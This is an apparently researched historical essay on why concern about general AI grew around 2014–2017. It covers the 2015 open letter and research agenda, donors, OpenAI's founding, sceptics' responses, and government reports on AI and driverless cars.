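Bostrom's book became a New York Times best-seller. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of him, Khatchadourian (2015) reported that Elon Musk recommended the book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and that Bill Gates could not see how anyone thought the problem unimportant. Khatchadourian suggested that the book drew a strong response because everyday technology increasingly seemed to reason. He may have had Watson and driverless cars partly in mind, but he also wrote that AI systems could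 barely guide a robot to open a door.

### The open letter of January 2015

Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), then CSER's director, the institute and Tallinn funded a private conference on AI in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015. An open letter followed on 11 January. In the institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, Galef (2015) explained the letter by saying that rapid progress made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable.

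The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), lists six recent successes: speech recognition, image classification, driverless vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question answering. It calls these "component tasks", a term that fits narrow AI well. Like the 2014 article by Hawking and his co-authors, it credits the successes to shared theory, data and processing power. It adds that even small improvements now brought large sums and further investment. The letter also names the AAAI panel as a forerunner. Panel members Horvitz, Selman, Boden and Mitchell signed it, as did IBM's vice president for cognitive computing. More than 11,000 people have now signed.

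The signatories disagreed about the danger. Tegmark wanted a text acceptable both to people who feared superintelligence and to critics such as Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, who thought the press had treated the field unfairly. Both camps signed. The letter is therefore good evidence that its signatories wanted more research, but not of what they expected from general AI.

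The agenda attached to the letter discusses driverless cars at much greater length than the letter does. Its final version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), covers them in its short-term section under law, ethics, verification and control. On liability, it observes that carmakers who halved America's roughly 40,000 annual road deaths might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than receive thanks. The agenda does not give question answering similar attention.

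They also explain why a proof of safety may not be enough. Such a proof has the form

if the environment satisfies *φ*, then the system's behaviour satisfies *ψ*.

The system can still do harm if *φ* is false in the real world. In Uber's 2018 crash, for example, the engineers had not accounted for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, such as Herzberg. Or *ψ* may be the wrong requirement. A robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible could keep emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. Russell and colleagues expected both problems to grow with a system's power, and used the same headings of verification, validity, security and control for the short and long term. They called vehicles a test-bed for handing control between machine and person, so driverless cars were useful to them even if the cars were no sign that general AI was close.

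"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argues for long-term safety research on the ground that the chance of building AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks is not negligible. As evidence, it cites Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. It compares the research to home insurance, which people buy although a fire is unlikely. The Rutherford story shows that an expert's confident denial can be wrong, but experts have also dismissed many things that never happened. The insurance argument is stronger because it needs only a modest probability, although it also assumes that research done so early would help.

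### Donors' explanations

On 15 January 2015, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots quotes his reason, that "AI safety is important". GiveWell reports that more than 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million. Money on that scale was new to the field, where Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute each ran on about $1 million a year. The number of applications overstates how many researchers had changed their minds, because some applicants must already have cared about the subject and others had an incentive to describe their work in the new terms.

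In August 2015 GiveWell explained at length why it was interested in AI. It had looked into the subject because the stakes were high and few philanthropists were paying attention. It then recommended *Superintelligence*, attended the Puerto Rico conference and studied the open letter. It also cited recent progress in machine learning and Müller and Bostrom's survey, but did not give Watson or driverless cars as separate reasons.

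One of GiveWell's arguments is weaker than it looks. GiveWell reasoned that if the open letter's signatories meant to support research on loss of control, that was a reason to worry. If they did not, their signing without comment suggested that capable people had failed to examine the question, which was also a reason to worry. Two opposite findings cannot both be evidence that the risk is real, and the second is at most a reason to investigate it.

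OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges from Musk and others. Its founders wrote that early researchers had hoped solving problems such as chess would reveal how to build human-level intelligence, but each solution proved less general than expected. They said deep learning had produced the best results in many fields because engineers no longer had to write a new algorithm for each problem. Their examples were images, speech and translation, and they mentioned neither Watson nor driverless cars. In an email to Musk that May, which became public in a later lawsuit, co-founder Sam Altman had argued more bluntly that if people were going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

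### The dissenters

Etzioni signed the letter but called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher told the press that he worried about it no more than he worried about overpopulation on Mars. *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016) describes the response to Bostrom's invited talk at that year's AAAI conference in Phoenix. Etzioni got a laugh by remarking that the talk contained no data, though he granted that the problem allowed none. Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiment could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University compared the discussion to responding to the discovery of DNA's structure by talking only about its abuses.

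Conitzer, an AI researcher, blamed the AI winters for much of this resistance. His colleagues had fought to make the field respectable after earlier exaggerated promises, and they distrusted anything that resembled hype. He thought Vardi's point also gave reason for concern, since some risks that nobody yet appreciated would turn out to be real.

In September 2016 Etzioni published a poll of AAAI's Fellows, senior researchers whom the association had honoured. Of the 80 who replied, none expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and wrote that experts did not see a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that a person can expect something in thirty years and still worry about it. Their logic was sound, and the poll had asked only about dates. The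 Fellows' view of the first ten years has held up, but perhaps narrowly. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI might surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in The New York Times in June 2016 that talk of distant risks drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. A month earlier, reporters at ProPublica had found that software used in American courts wrongly marked black defendants as likely reoffenders at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Russell and colleagues' short-term agenda partly supports Crawford's complaint. It covers jobs, weapons and privacy, and includes a warning that lost income may fall unequally by race, class and gender, but it leaves out biased decisions by software.

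In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worry about AI catastrophe crowds out worry about bias and misinformation. They studied more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about the public, but it leaves open whether funders and officials, whose money and time are limited, made a worse choice.

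### Reports from Stanford, Washington and Strasbourg

The first AI100 panel, whose 17 members included Etzioni and Brynjolfsson, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The members wrote that no machine had long-term goals of its own and that none was likely to in the near future. They described Watson mainly as an efficient way of organising and retrieving information. They expected much more from driverless cars, which they thought would be most people's first experience of an AI system with a physical body and would therefore strongly influence public opinion of AI. Later polls give this prediction little support, since Americans' fear of the cars and their concern about AI did not rise and fall together.

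The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016. The report listed Watson's victory and the success of driverless cars in DARPA's races as milestones in the field's history, but attributed the wave of progress that began around 2010 to large amounts of data, better machine learning and more powerful computers. It agreed with the experts consulted that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about it should have little effect on current policy. Driverless vehicles mattered more in a second report, on the economy, that December. It estimated that they could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs.

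On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose laws on robots. Members wanted a register of advanced robots, a European agency, and compulsory insurance. They also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" who could be responsible for damage. The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, and cites the growth in robot sales as a practical reason to act. Members considered the car industry the sector most urgently in need of common rules, and thought AI might surpass human intellect in the long term. They evidently saw driverless cars as the pressing case, but their proposals covered robots in general, and their concern about AI surpassing humans did not depend on the cars.

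### Weighing the rival causes

Deep learning, Bostrom's book, AlphaGo and donors' money could also explain the new concern with general AI, though their dates rule out some explanations.

| Year | Possible causes | Laws, institutes and documents |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | Google's announcement; Watson's win | Nevada's law |
| 2012 | Deep learning's image-recognition win | Cambridge's centre; California's law |
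| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind; *Superintelligence* | Future of Life Institute; AI100 |
| 2015 | Musk's $10 million | The open letter; OpenAI |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | NHTSA's letter; Stanford and White House reports |
| 2017 | | European Parliament's resolution |

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, too late to have caused the institutes, the letter or OpenAI. Musk's gift came four days after the letter, so it paid for a programme that others had already proposed. Bostrom's book also came too late to have prompted the Cambridge centre, but it clearly influenced the events of 2015. The Future of Life Institute's longer list of topics, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, thanks him for a "seminal" work.

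Deep learning's breakthrough came in autumn 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Each program could make five guesses per picture, and theirs missed the right answer 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, and he and Hinton both signed the 2015 letter.

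This success was a better reason to expect general AI than Watson's quiz win. As Conitzer explains, researchers had used separate special-purpose programs for speech, images and games, and now one family of techniques worked on all of them. That was still far from general AI, but it was evidence of breadth, which Watson and driverless cars could not provide. The OpenAI founders gave the same reason in their announcement.

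These documents are not independent of one another, however. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that all three founders of the Cambridge centre signed the 2015 letter. The centre's advisers Hawking and Musk also signed it. Tallinn co-founded two of the institutes and helped pay for the conference. A small group was behind much of the record, and some of its worries predated both the Watson and driverless car demonstrations. Deep learning and Bostrom's book best explain why so many mainstream researchers and donors joined the group in 2014 and 2015. Watson and the cars probably helped make the subject seem less fanciful to newcomers, but the founders and donors who explained their motives seldom gave either as the reason.

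### What still operates in 2026

California's 2012 law remains the basis for the state's driverless car permits, including Waymo's. Nevada has loosened its rules. In 2017, a senator told colleagues that the state was scaling back the powers it had given the regulator in 2011 (Nevada Legislature, 2017). Officials repealed one of the original testing rules in 2019 (Nevada Administrative Code, *Testing and Operation of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2012). Nevada still requires that a fully driverless car be able to bring itself to a safe condition if its software fails (Nevada Revised Statutes, *Requirements for testing or operating vehicle upon highways in this State*).

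Google dropped its car without a steering wheel in 2017. Waymo built its taxi service on vehicles with steering wheels, so it never needed NHTSA's interpretation of "driver". The agency changed some crash-protection standards in 2022 to allow for cars without manual controls, and in 2025 it exempted such a car made by Amazon-owned Zoox. Zoox began offering free rides in Las Vegas that September.

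The European Commission never proposed making robots "electronic persons", an idea that more than 150 specialists opposed in an open letter in 2018. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead puts duties on the companies and organisations that make and use AI. Some apply specifically to general-purpose models, which did not exist when the European Parliament voted on electronic persons. The White House reports of 2016 were advisory, and later administrations have replaced most of the policies in them.

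Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024 after years of disputes between the institute and the philosophy faculty. The Cambridge centre continues as part of a larger institute on technology. AI100 published a second panel report in 2021, and its leaders set out new research priorities in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024).

Volunteers ran the Future of Life Institute in 2015, but it now has more than 35 full-time staff. Its 2015 letter called for research, but its autumn 2025 statement, with about 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. OpenAI has changed most. Its founders promised research free from the need to earn a return, but it took on outside investors in 2019 and reorganised its business in 2025 as a for-profit company under a non-profit foundation.
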